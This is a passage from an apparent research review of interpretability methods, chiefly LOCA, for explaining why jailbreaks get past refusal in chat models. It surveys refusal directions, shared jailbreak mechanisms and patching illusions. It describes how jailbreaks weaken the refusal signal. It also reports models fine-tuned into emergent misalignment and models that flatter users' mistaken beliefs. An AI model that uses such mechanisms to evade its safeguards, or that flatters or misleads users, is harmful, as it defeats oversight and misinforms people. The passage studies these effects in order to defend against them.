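If a label correctly describes why a patch worked, it should predict what the same patch will do on other prompts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses patching to test labels in a similar way. If a neuron represents years, then copying its value from one prompt of the form "The year after Y is" into another with a different Y should change the second prompt's answer to match the first's.

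The code feature at layer 11 could be tested like this:

1. Write down a prediction in advance. If the label is right, lowering the feature should bring the model closer to refusal on jailbreaks that present a request as a programming task, and have little effect on those that present it as fiction.
2. Collect 20 successful jailbreaks of each kind that nobody used to write the label.
3. On each one, lower the component by 1.48 at a punctuation mark near the end of the user's message, and record the change in KL divergence from the refusal. The size of the change should be fixed. With a new reference value for each prompt, the patch would do nothing wherever the two runs happened to agree, and that could look like evidence that the feature has no effect.
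4. Repeat the runs with a random direction and the same size of change, a control that *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses for steering. Repeat them again with a feature that has a similar direction but a different label.

In the case study, LOCA lowered this feature after raising the one at "assistant", so the test should be run with and without that patch. This takes about 300 runs of the model, or six seconds at the 50 runs a second assumed earlier.

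If the patch brought the model closer to refusal on 17 of the 20 programming jailbreaks and 3 of the 20 fictional ones, while the random direction had little effect, the result would support the label. If the numbers were 17 and 16, the feature would affect refusal much more generally than its label describes, and the explanation based on code would probably be wrong. If patching the similar feature had the same effect, the test would support a broader label that covers both features.

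## What have experiments on refusal and misaligned answers found?

In most experiments on refusal before LOCA, researchers looked for explanations that hold across prompts. They found directions that produce refusal in many models, and some evidence that different jailbreaks have something in common. Kumar and Ahuja designed LOCA to find out why a particular jailbreak succeeded, which these results don't explain.

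### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They calculated this vector at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then used separate prompts to choose the one that controlled refusal best. Adding $r$ at every token position in its layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B normally answers a request for three physical benefits of yoga, but with $r$ added it refused and described yoga as potentially harmful.

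This experiment uses steering, which applies the same change to every prompt. The result shows that a large enough component along $r$ produces refusal, and it suggests that a successful jailbreak leaves this component too small. It doesn't identify what in the jailbreak makes the component small. Similarly, the yoga refusal doesn't identify what in a prompt leads to refusal, because nothing in the yoga request caused it.

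Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, question whether refusal has only one direction. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests for professional advice, and of questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, in much the same proportion. The style of the refusal varied with the direction. For instance, some refusals cited a policy, and others asked for missing information.

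Joad and colleagues found a core set of SAE features that was active across many kinds of refusal, and other features specific to one kind. They read the features only at the token just before the reply, so the shared core may reflect the decision to refuse more than the reasons for it. In their steering experiments, 11 different directions produced refusal about equally well, so success with one of them is weak evidence that the model was using that one.

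### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

Even if refusals share a common mechanism, different jailbreaks may block it in different ways. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they averaged the difference between the activations on the jailbreak and on the plain request, at the end of the instruction in a middle layer. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" at every token while the model processed previously successful jailbreaks of the same type and of other types.

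| Model | Success rate after subtracting a jailbreak vector | Success rate after subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% |

The middle column gives the range over the different vectors, each averaged over all the types of jailbreak in the test. In three of the models, subtracting the vector derived from jailbreaks that end in a string of characters meaningless to a human reader stopped every jailbreak in the test. The random vectors had the same length as the others, so the size of the change can't explain the results. Some of the reduction with random vectors came from broken or truncated answers, whereas the jailbreak vectors mostly led to clear refusals.

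Ball and colleagues reasonably conclude that the jailbreaks share a component, but this component may reflect the fact that the model answered, not the mechanism that led it to answer. Every jailbreak vector comes from comparing prompts that the model mostly answered with prompts that it mostly refused, so each vector probably includes the difference between answering and refusing. Subtracting any of them would then push the model towards refusal, even if each type of jailbreak worked through a different mechanism.

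Ball and colleagues also tested one possible shared mechanism, that jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activation at the end of the instruction less similar to a "harmfulness" direction. The effect was much weaker in MPT 7B, and jailbreaks that reduced this similarity more were not necessarily more successful. In Qwen, one type of jailbreak succeeded 97% of the time with only a small reduction. They describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

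Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) found evidence for several mechanisms in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes were accurate for the families of attack in their training data but did not transfer well to others. This is compatible with Ball and colleagues' result. If several kinds of prompt weaken the same refusal signal, restoring the signal will stop them all, but a probe that detects only one way of weakening it will miss the rest.

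### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give a different reason to doubt the single-direction account. They compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, including the chat template. The most useful cases were the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations resembled those for other harmful instructions at the first position and those for other accepted instructions at the second. So activations at the first position seem to represent whether the request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse.

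This could still be a coincidence of where the researchers looked, so they added a causal test. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether following the instruction could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". It normally replied "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the instruction, changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request, but generally only the harmfulness direction changed its judgement of the request.

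For jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low overall, but for some the harmfulness signal stayed high, meaning that the model represented the request as harmful and answered it anyway. Andy Zou and colleagues had reported something similar in 2023. According to Kumar and Ahuja, the model in that work correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

This seems to contradict Ball and colleagues, who found less "harmfulness" in successful jailbreaks. The choice of token may explain part of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues built their harmfulness direction at the tag that ends the instruction, where they note that activations are directly related to refusal. When they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. This would make sense if the first direction had measured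 a mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

When LOCA's patches bring back a refusal, they could have restored the model's judgement that the request is harmful, or only the signal to refuse. The flip test gives the same result in both cases. Asking Zhao and colleagues' question about harm with the patches in place could distinguish them, but Kumar and Ahuja don't report such a test. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. If so, restoring a judgement of harm would take different features for a request about weapons than for one about fraud.

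### Three borderline requests

Lee and colleagues come closer to a local explanation, because they looked for features that could lead to refusal on particular prompts. They divide refusal into three stages: early layers determine whether the model will refuse, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn it into words. Arditi and colleagues had studied the second stage, and Lee and colleagues investigated the first.

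They wrote three requests that Gemma 2 2B answers but comes close to refusing: one for a strategy for hugging a person, one about running a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and one about getting a client to pay for a service. They ranked the SAE features at layer 5 by gradient, then steered with top-ranked features one at a time, usually at each feature's highest activation on Neuronpedia. They steered only at the prompt tokens, not while the model generated its reply.

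| Request | Feature added | What the refusal mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging a person | Sexual content | Sexually explicit material |
| Hugging a person | Domination | Hugging someone without consent |
| Experiment on a bacterium | Infectious disease | A potentially dangerous pathogen |
| Payment from a client | Scam | Refusing to explain how to scam people |
| Payment from a client | Hiding | Concealing the origin of money |

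Steering directly along the refusal direction also made the model refuse, but it gave different reasons. On the payment request, the model said, while refusing, that asking for money for a service is legitimate. In another test on the hugging request, features chosen at random moved the activation along the refusal direction much less than the top-ranked features did. The features at the other end of the ranking, which should make refusal less likely, included ones for greetings, farewells and social gestures.

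A reader's comment on the post argues that the wording of a refusal is at best circumstantial evidence of why the model refused, because the model seems to decide to refuse first and then write a justification. Steering makes the wording even weaker evidence, since adding a scam feature to every token of the prompt makes the model more likely to write about scams, whether or not that content caused the refusal. The flips are better evidence because they show that these features can lead to refusal.

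Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they wrote the prompts by hand and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. The experiment included no jailbreak and no refused version of the same request, so it couldn't show which feature was missing when the model answered. But it supports the idea behind LOCA that different content can lead to refusal through different early features.

### How Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA

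Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on four chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3. The jailbreaks came from WhatFeatures, Kirch and colleagues' dataset of 10,800 attempts using 35 methods. Each model generated a reply of up to 512 tokens to every attempt, always using the most likely next token. An automatic grader from HarmBench, a set of tests for harmful behaviour, then judged whether the jailbreak had succeeded.

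They reserved 20% of the attempts for testing and used the rest only to calculate the refusal direction that Lee and colleagues' method needs. From the test attempts, they kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. This left 225 pairs for Llama, 222 for Qwen, 334 for Gemma 2 and 438 for Gemma 3, or about 10% to 20% of the roughly 2,160 test attempts. To save computing time, they used only 140 of the Gemma 3 pairs.

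The caption of the main results figure gives a different number, 50 jailbreak requests, which is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper. If all of 225 pairs flip, the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed 1.3%. If all of 50 pairs flip, that limit rises to about 6%. Either sample is large enough to distinguish a method that nearly always works from others that usually fail.

The filter also makes the sample uneven. Some jailbreak methods succeed far more often than others, so they contribute more pairs, and an average over the pairs mostly reflects those methods.

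Each of the three search methods applied 20 patches at one layer, and Kumar and Ahuja repeated this for all the layers with a suitable SAE except the last. They measured the results in four ways:

- KL-AUC is the area under the curve of KL divergence against the number of patches, divided by the number of patches. It is roughly the average divergence from the refusal over the whole search, so a method scores well only if its first few patches already bring the output close.
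- LD-AUC is the same kind of average for a logit difference. This one compares a single token, the first token of the refusal, and measures how far its logit in the patched run is from its logit in the original run.
- Minimal patches is the number of patches before the most likely first token matches that of the refusal. A pair that never gets there counts as 20.
- Refusal rate is the share of pairs whose first token matches after all 20 patches.

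The averages need careful reading because a pair that never flips is counted as 20 patches, the cap. If nine pairs out of ten flip after 6 patches and the tenth never flips, the average is 7.4, although no pair took 7 or 8 patches. If a method usually fails, its average will be close to 20, and readers can't tell from it whether 25 or 2,000 patches would have been enough.

### Results on four models

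| Model | Eligible pairs | Where LOCA restored refusal | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | Early layers, with a refusal rate of 100% at layer 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 (140 tested) | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | Generally by layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 | 222 | Layer 22 | 10 |

The paper's text reports a 100% refusal rate at layer 38 for Gemma 2. This must be a mistake for Gemma 3, since Gemma 2 2B has only 26 layers.

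LOCA did better than both other methods on all four models. Kumar and Ahuja report that the methods adapted from Lee and colleagues and from Yeo and colleagues routinely failed to restore refusal even with 20 patches, and did little better at later layers. LOCA improved at later layers, where it needed fewer patches and stayed closer to the refusal throughout the search.

LOCA works much earlier in Llama than in Gemma 3. Layer 7 is less than a quarter of the way through Llama's 32 layers, while layer 36 is more than halfway through Gemma 3's 62. One possible reason is that the layers that determine refusal come later in Gemma 3. Another is that Llama's SAEs, unlike Gemma's, were trained partly on chats. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

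Kumar and Ahuja compare LOCA's six to eight patches with the steering by Arditi and colleagues, which changed the activation at every token of the prompt, perhaps 50 to 200 of them. LOCA changes far fewer components, but its intervention may well take longer to describe. The steering adds the same vector at every token of every prompt, whereas LOCA chooses a token and a feature for each patch and starts again for each jailbreak. The goals also differed, since Arditi and colleagues wanted a change that works on any prompt and LOCA's patches only have to work on one.

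Kumar and Ahuja developed LOCA because they suspected that different jailbreaks work through different concepts, but their results leave this mostly untested. One could test it by counting how often the same features appear in the explanations of hundreds of jailbreaks, both within and across types. They report the number and positions of patches for the whole sample, but interpret the features in only one jailbreak. A single feature at the template token "assistant" might be part of most explanations, which would favour a global account of jailbreaks.

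### Which part of the method makes the difference?

Kumar and Ahuja tested two weaker versions of LOCA on Gemma 2. Together with LOCA itself, these cover three of the four combinations of LOCA's two main design choices.

| | Patches ranked once | Scores recomputed after each patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient averaged over tokens | First weaker version | Not tested |
| Separate gradient for each token | Second weaker version | LOCA |

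LOCA did better than both versions, and its lead over the second shows that recomputing the scores helps. The value of separate gradients is less certain, because there is no result for a version that averaged the gradients but recomputed the scores. Such a version might close some of the gap between the first version and LOCA.

Kumar and Ahuja treat the two rival methods as variants of the first weaker version with different output measures, and they use the ablation to explain why those methods do poorly. This plausibly explains most of the gap. Comparing the first weaker version directly with the rivals would show how much the measure matters, since all three rank once and average or add up the gradients.

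The ablation used the model on which LOCA needed the most patches, an average of 12. Recomputing the scores could help less on Llama, which needed fewer patches, because a shorter search has fewer chances to benefit from new scores. When a jailbreak takes only one patch, recomputing changes nothing.

### Which tokens does LOCA patch?

The positions of the patches give some evidence about which token positions refusal depends on. Kumar and Ahuja recorded whether each patch in Llama fell in the user's message or in the template tokens after it, and whether it fell on a word or on punctuation.

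| Layer in Llama | Position | Type of token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mostly the user's message | No strong preference |
| 7 | No strong preference | No strong preference |
| 15 | Mostly the template, with some in the user's message | Almost all punctuation |

The results for layers 5, 10 and 15 of Gemma 2 were similar. The pattern fits the three stages of refusal that Lee and colleagues describe. In early layers, the information about the request is still at the words that express it. By the middle layers, attention has moved it to the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

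The columns of this table are not independent, because Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation, including the word "assistant". Any shift of patches from the message to the template therefore also tends to count as a shift from words to punctuation. This definition does not explain one finding. At layer 15, some patches still fall in the user's message, and most of these must be on punctuation because nearly all patches at that layer are. Full stops and brackets seem to collect information about the text before them, which would also fit the punctuation patches in the case study.

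The raw shares also understate the preference for template tokens, because only five tokens follow the user's message in Llama's chat format, while the message may contain hundreds. If "no strong preference" at layer 7 means that the patches divide about evenly between the message and the template tokens, then those five tokens receive about as many patches as the whole message, whereas a search that picked tokens at random would rarely select them.

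Patches at these positions have the largest predicted effect on the reply, but these may not be the positions where the model determines whether a request is harmful. The template tokens are close to the output, and every reply depends on them. A patch there can be very effective because it changes the decision directly, even when the reason for the decision lies earlier in the prompt.

### What the first token misses

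LOCA's search and main measurements use only the first token of the reply. Yeo and colleagues had already warned that refusal is hard to identify from one token. In their experiments, features chosen only for their effect on the next token influenced whole replies much less than features chosen using the refusal direction.

The test fails most clearly when the refusal and the jailbroken reply begin with the same word, because it can then pass before any patching. Kumar and Ahuja checked how common this is:

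| Model | Successful jailbreaks checked | Same first word as the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,018 | 102 (10.0%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,504 | 82 (5.5%) |

In one such failure they describe, the model refuses in its first sentence and then gives a second answer that complies. In the other, the refusal begins with the pronoun "I", and the jailbroken reply begins with the Roman numeral "I" at the start of a list.

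If 10% of the Llama test pairs have matching first words, as in the larger set, then up to 10 percentage points of the 100% refusal rate at layer 7 could come from pairs that passed without any patch. Such pairs would also lower the average number of patches, because they count as zero. An average of 6.0 over all pairs would be about 6.7 over the pairs that needed patching. The rival methods benefit from the same pairs, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the absolute figures.

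The overlap is rare for most jailbreaking methods but very common for a few. Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers can therefore predict where the test will fail and be careful with those methods. Researchers could also remove every pair with matching first words and report the results again.

Even when the first words differ, the test can be wrong in two ways. It can count a patched reply as a success when the reply begins like the refusal but then turns into an answer. It can also count a refusal as a failure because it is worded differently, for example if it begins with "Sorry" and the original refusal began with "I".

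To check for such problems, Kumar and Ahuja generated complete replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks at each layer and scored them with the HarmBench grader. At every layer, fewer jailbreaks succeeded with LOCA's patches than with those of either rival method. This result supports the ranking of the three methods and is good evidence that LOCA's patches affect more than the first word.

However, they generated these replies after all 20 patches. An explanation of a jailbreak contains only the patches up to the first flip, usually six to eight in Llama's early layers, and the later patches may have kept the reply from turning into an answer. The check therefore doesn't show whether the short explanations produce a complete refusal. The grader also checks only whether the reply carries out the harmful request, so a confused or empty reply would count as a success for the patches even though it isn't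 a refusal. Kumar and Ahuja add that, in their experience, the grader tends to classify some successful jailbreaks as harmless.

A better check would stop at the first flip, generate the whole reply, and ask a grader whether the model refused. For Llama at one layer, this would take 225 replies, fewer than the 1,050 in Kumar and Ahuja's own check if it covered all seven layers and all three methods. They also suggest changing the search to minimise the divergence over the first several tokens. This would help when replies share only an opening word, but less when a reply starts with a whole sentence of refusal.

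### Whole replies and other kinds of misbehaviour

Refusal is convenient for patching because, unlike many other kinds of unwanted behaviour, it often shows in the first word. A reply that gives bad medical advice can begin the same way as one that gives good advice. If first-order scores are useful for explaining behaviour in general, they should also work when the output measure covers the whole reply.

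Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested this at OpenAI with a method they call latent attribution, using two models that sometimes misbehaved. OpenAI had fine-tuned the first to give inaccurate health information, and the model also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs in an undesirable way. For each model, the researchers collected prompts that sometimes led to a good reply and sometimes to a bad one, which gave them 35 pairs of replies from the first model and 148 from the second.

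The researchers scored each SAE feature by its estimated effect on the probability of the complete bad reply, subtracted its score for the good reply to the same prompt, and averaged the difference over the pairs of replies. They then kept the 100 highest-scoring features. Many of the top features in the health model were obviously related to misbehaviour. The output tokens closest to their directions included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

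A high score is only an estimate, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested each of the 100 features by steering with it and having GPT-5 grade the new replies. They lowered each feature in the misaligned model to see whether the model behaved better, and raised it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether that model behaved worse. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models.

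Features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour more often, and had a larger average effect, in both case studies and both directions of steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say this is unsurprising, since only attribution selects features for their effect. But the result shows that first-order scores can be used to find features that control the character of whole replies, and that this isn't limited to refusal.

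The same feature came first in both case studies. It was also the strongest of all the features tested for making the well-behaved models misbehave, increasing misaligned replies by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. In ordinary text, it is most active in emotionally charged political argument, and raising it produced aggressive, incendiary replies. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Its importance to both behaviours is surprising, because flattering a user's mistaken beliefs doesn't seem especially provocative.

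This doesn't show that the feature explains any one bad reply, because the ranking averages over tokens, prompts and pairs. Averaging reduces noise but favours features with a moderate effect everywhere. Suppose one feature scores 0.1 in all 35 pairs, while another scores 2 in one pair and 0 in the other 34. The second averages about 0.06 and ranks lower, even though it may be the whole reason for the reply in which it appeared.

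Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with one feature at a time and measured how often behaviour changed over many new replies. They did not look for the fewest changes that would turn one particular bad reply into a good one, so the figure of 100 is a limit on how many candidates to test, not an estimate of how many changes are needed.

LOCA would not work unmodified on the reply pairs used in latent attribution. The good and the bad reply follow the same prompt in the same model, so every activation on the prompt is identical, and copying one of these activations from one run to the other changes nothing. The replies differ only because the model randomly chose a different token at some point. A local version of latent attribution would need another source of replacement values, such as each feature's average over many prompts. It could then take one pair and search for the fewest features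 whose replacement makes the good reply more probable than the bad one.

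## Can a patch flip the output by a route the model does not normally use?

A flip shows that the patched values can produce a refusal, but not that the model normally produces refusals that way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the best-known example of a patch that works by another route.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

The example is a small network that copies a number $x$ from its input to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

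$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

Suppose the target input is 1 and the reference input is 5. The first two units are (1, 0) in the target run and (5, 0) in the reference run, so they differ by (4, 0). The component of this difference along the diagonal direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$ is 2.83. Patching along $v$ therefore adds $2.83\,v = (2, 2)$ and gives (3, 2). The second unit is now 2, although it was 0 in both runs, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

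| Patch in the target run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units, along the diagonal only | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying the first two units in full does not change the output, but copying one component of their activations reproduces the reference output exactly. Someone who saw only the second result would conclude that these units carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

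They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gives something to, so the correct next word is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent, to make the model prefer "John" to "Mary". They ran it on the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier research had found unimportant for this task, and on the residual stream just after that layer.

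The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect. We can therefore remove the part of a learned direction that lies in those dimensions and patch along the rest. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the two names tie on average.

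| What they patched | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and copying the whole activation slightly helped the right name. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP had learned. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Every direction there can affect at least one later component, so for that column they treated a direction as disconnected if three attention heads known to matter for the task don't read it.

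### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test also rules out correct explanations. In the toy network, even the third unit has a large disconnected part, because raising $h_3$ by 2 while lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove this part, the patch raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

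That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than unit length. Patching along a direction normally uses a unit vector, which gives an output of 5 here. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example it removes the objection. But the diagonal direction also passes the rescaled test, because the toy network has a single output and the connected part of any direction therefore points along (0, 2, 1). The example therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. The GPT-2 results are better evidence that it does.

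Wu and colleagues also criticise those results because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about 50% on the measure in the table. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often spread a signal over several components, so a component that moves the preference halfway is important even if it can't flip the answer alone.

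Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Another objection, from Wu and colleagues, is that such a direction may simply mean "give the other answer" and would probably fail on other facts. The same objection applies to LOCA because it chooses and tests its patches on a single pair of prompts.

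The remaining dispute is about what counts as a mechanism. Since $2h_2 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2)$, one can describe the toy network as computing $x - x + x$, with two copies of the input that normally cancel. The diagonal patch changes only one of these copies. Wu and colleagues consider this a fact about how the network represents its input. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but find it implausible for GPT-2, because similar cancelling pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. They also concede that their view assumes heads and MLPs are the right units. If one may rotate the toy network's hidden units freely, the diagonal direction can become the ordinary one. Both descriptions predict the same outputs, so observing more flips won't settle the dispute.

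### Could this happen with LOCA?

LOCA can give this kind of direction a high score because it multiplies the gradient along $v$ by the difference between the runs along $v$. For the first two units of the toy network, the gradient of the output is (0, 2) and the difference is (4, 0). These are perpendicular, so the predicted effect of copying both units in full is zero. Along the diagonal, the predicted effect is 1.41 × 2.83 = 4, where the gradient of 1.41 comes from the dormant unit and the difference of 2.83 comes from the disconnected one.

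The problem is less likely because the SAE's directions were not trained to produce a flip, although LOCA does pick the best of millions. LOCA also reduces the risk by patching the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it. This protection is weaker when the patch is in the middle of a long jailbreak, since later layers can still get information from the other tokens.

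The experimenter could check for the illusion with one extra run that copies the whole reference activation at each patched token, instead of one component. If the output flips again, there is no sign of the illusion. If it doesn't, the small patch may have worked by separating components that normally change together. But the output could also fail to flip because the whole activation brings in other differences that favour compliance, so this result would suggest the illusion without proving it.

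### Activations that no prompt produces

The patched units (3, 2, 1) don't have the form $(x, 0, x)$, so no input to the toy network produces them, even though each value came from a real run. Similarly, some people are 1.85 metres tall and some weigh 4 kilograms, but no one has both measurements at once.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching almost unavoidably produces activations outside the model's natural range. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates contains every such mixture of its own points. They also tested three methods on language models: adding an average difference,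 replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions, and DAS. Each method produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison sample of natural activations was.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the steered activation. Even a steering vector chosen to force a match at one token fails to match at the next. This second result is also relevant to patching, because copying one activation doesn't copy the history behind it. But exact equality is a very strict standard. Prompts are countable and activation space is continuous, so almost any change gives an activation that no prompt produces. The theorem doesn't establish how far away the nearest natural activation is, or whether the model treats the two differently.

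Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which doesn't affect later layers, from "pernicious" divergence, which activates a hidden pathway. In their example, a network assigns an input to class A when the sum of three hidden units is above zero, and the third unit is zero on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes moves two class B inputs into class A. For one, the sum rises to 0.25 through the first unit, which class A inputs also use. For the other, it rises to 0.5, all from the third unit. Moving this second activation back among the natural ones for class A undoes the flip. The same intervention can therefore flip one input by a normal route and another by an abnormal one, and the output alone doesn't show which route was used.

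They also show that a patch can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. They advise researchers to report how far their patches diverge and to test them in several contexts.

### Is patching closer to normal than steering?

Kumar and Ahuja write that they chose patching partly because it allows "within-distribution changes", while steering may push the model into states it never reaches. They report no measurements for either claim.

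There is good evidence for the part of the claim that concerns the size of the change. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested steering vectors that made Qwen put verbs into the past tense and Llama translate English into Spanish. The vectors were respectively 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural difference between a run that performed the task and one that didn't. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. LOCA can't make changes this large, because it never moves a component past its reference value. Shih and colleagues selected settings where steering worked especially well, so their figures may not be typical.

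They also copied the real activation from the successful run into the other run, at one layer and the last token. This produced less than 2% of the effect of patching that layer and all later ones. An outsized vector worked where the natural activation did not, the same warning sign as in GPT-2's MLP.

Steering isn't always so extreme. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise all kept Gemma 3's activations within natural variation. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because natural activations at those positions are so alike that 95% of pairs have a cosine of at least 0.997, and an activation at 0.99 would be unusual. It is more convincing that patching one token recovered 24.3% of the difference in confidence, while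 a patch at the next token that was equally similar to the original activations recovered none.

LOCA's patches can leave the natural distribution in two ways. First, they combine one component from the plain request with thousands from the jailbreak, as in the disc example. Second, they may take a value from the wrong kind of token. LOCA matches the user's words by position, so a full stop can receive a component that is ordinary for "How" but never occurs at a full stop. Patches in the chat template avoid this second problem because each token gets its value from the same token in the other prompt. LOCA's changes are therefore probably smaller than those of typical steering, but it is unknown whether they stay within the distribution.

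Researchers could measure how unusual a patched activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, computes its Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average activation adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The library flags any distance above 2 and classifies a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. A threshold of 2 is far too low for a whole residual stream. If activations with 4,096 coordinates followed a normal distribution, a typical one would be at a distance of about 64. A better threshold would be based on the distances of natural activations at the same kind of token.

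Other researchers try to keep altered activations natural:

- Grant and colleagues train DAS with a penalty for diverging from natural activations that have the desired values. In a Llama-based model, they added a small penalty to the usual training objective, and divergence fell without loss of accuracy. On synthetic data, they trained with the penalty alone. The divergence was then 0.007, compared with 0.032 under the usual objective, and accuracy was no lower. Lower divergence also went with better performance on new classes. The penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't exclude them.
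- *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) fits a curve through a model's activations and steers along it. The predictions stayed closer to the intended ones than with steering in a straight line.
- *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations, which can then guide altered activations back towards natural ones.

The first remedy needs a direction that can still be trained, but LOCA takes its directions from a dictionary that has already been trained. The other two could correct an activation after LOCA has patched it, but the correction would change many other components, so the explanation would no longer consist of a few patches. They are more useful as a test, because if the model still refuses after the correction, the refusal probably didn't depend on an unnatural state.

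### Why does random matching work?

Kumar and Ahuja also tried matching the jailbreak's instruction tokens to those of the plain request by similarity of activations and at random. On Llama, both methods worked about as well as matching by position. They call the random result counterintuitive and say it needs more investigation. They hypothesize that most tokens in the plain request have activations in the same "safety" subspace, so a value from any of them works.

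On a less favourable reading, the patches may import a general refusal signal and correct nothing specific to this jailbreak, if every token of a refused request carries much the same signal. Patching would then resemble steering along the refusal direction, but at a few well-chosen tokens instead of all of them. The patches would still flip the output, but the explanation would be the same for every jailbreak.

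We may not need either reading to explain much of the result. All three schemes match the template tokens one to one, and at layer 15 most of Llama's patches fall on those tokens. LOCA also searches after the matching, so if a random scheme gives one token a useless value, LOCA can choose another. The result is most informative at layer 3, where most patches are in the user's message.

Changing the reference prompt would distinguish between the two interpretations. The experimenter keeps the tokens and directions that LOCA chose for, say, the firearms jailbreak, but takes the values from another prompt. The flip test should use a grader that recognises any refusal, since the model may word its refusal of another request differently.

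| Source of the values | If the patches correct something specific to this request | If they import a general refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
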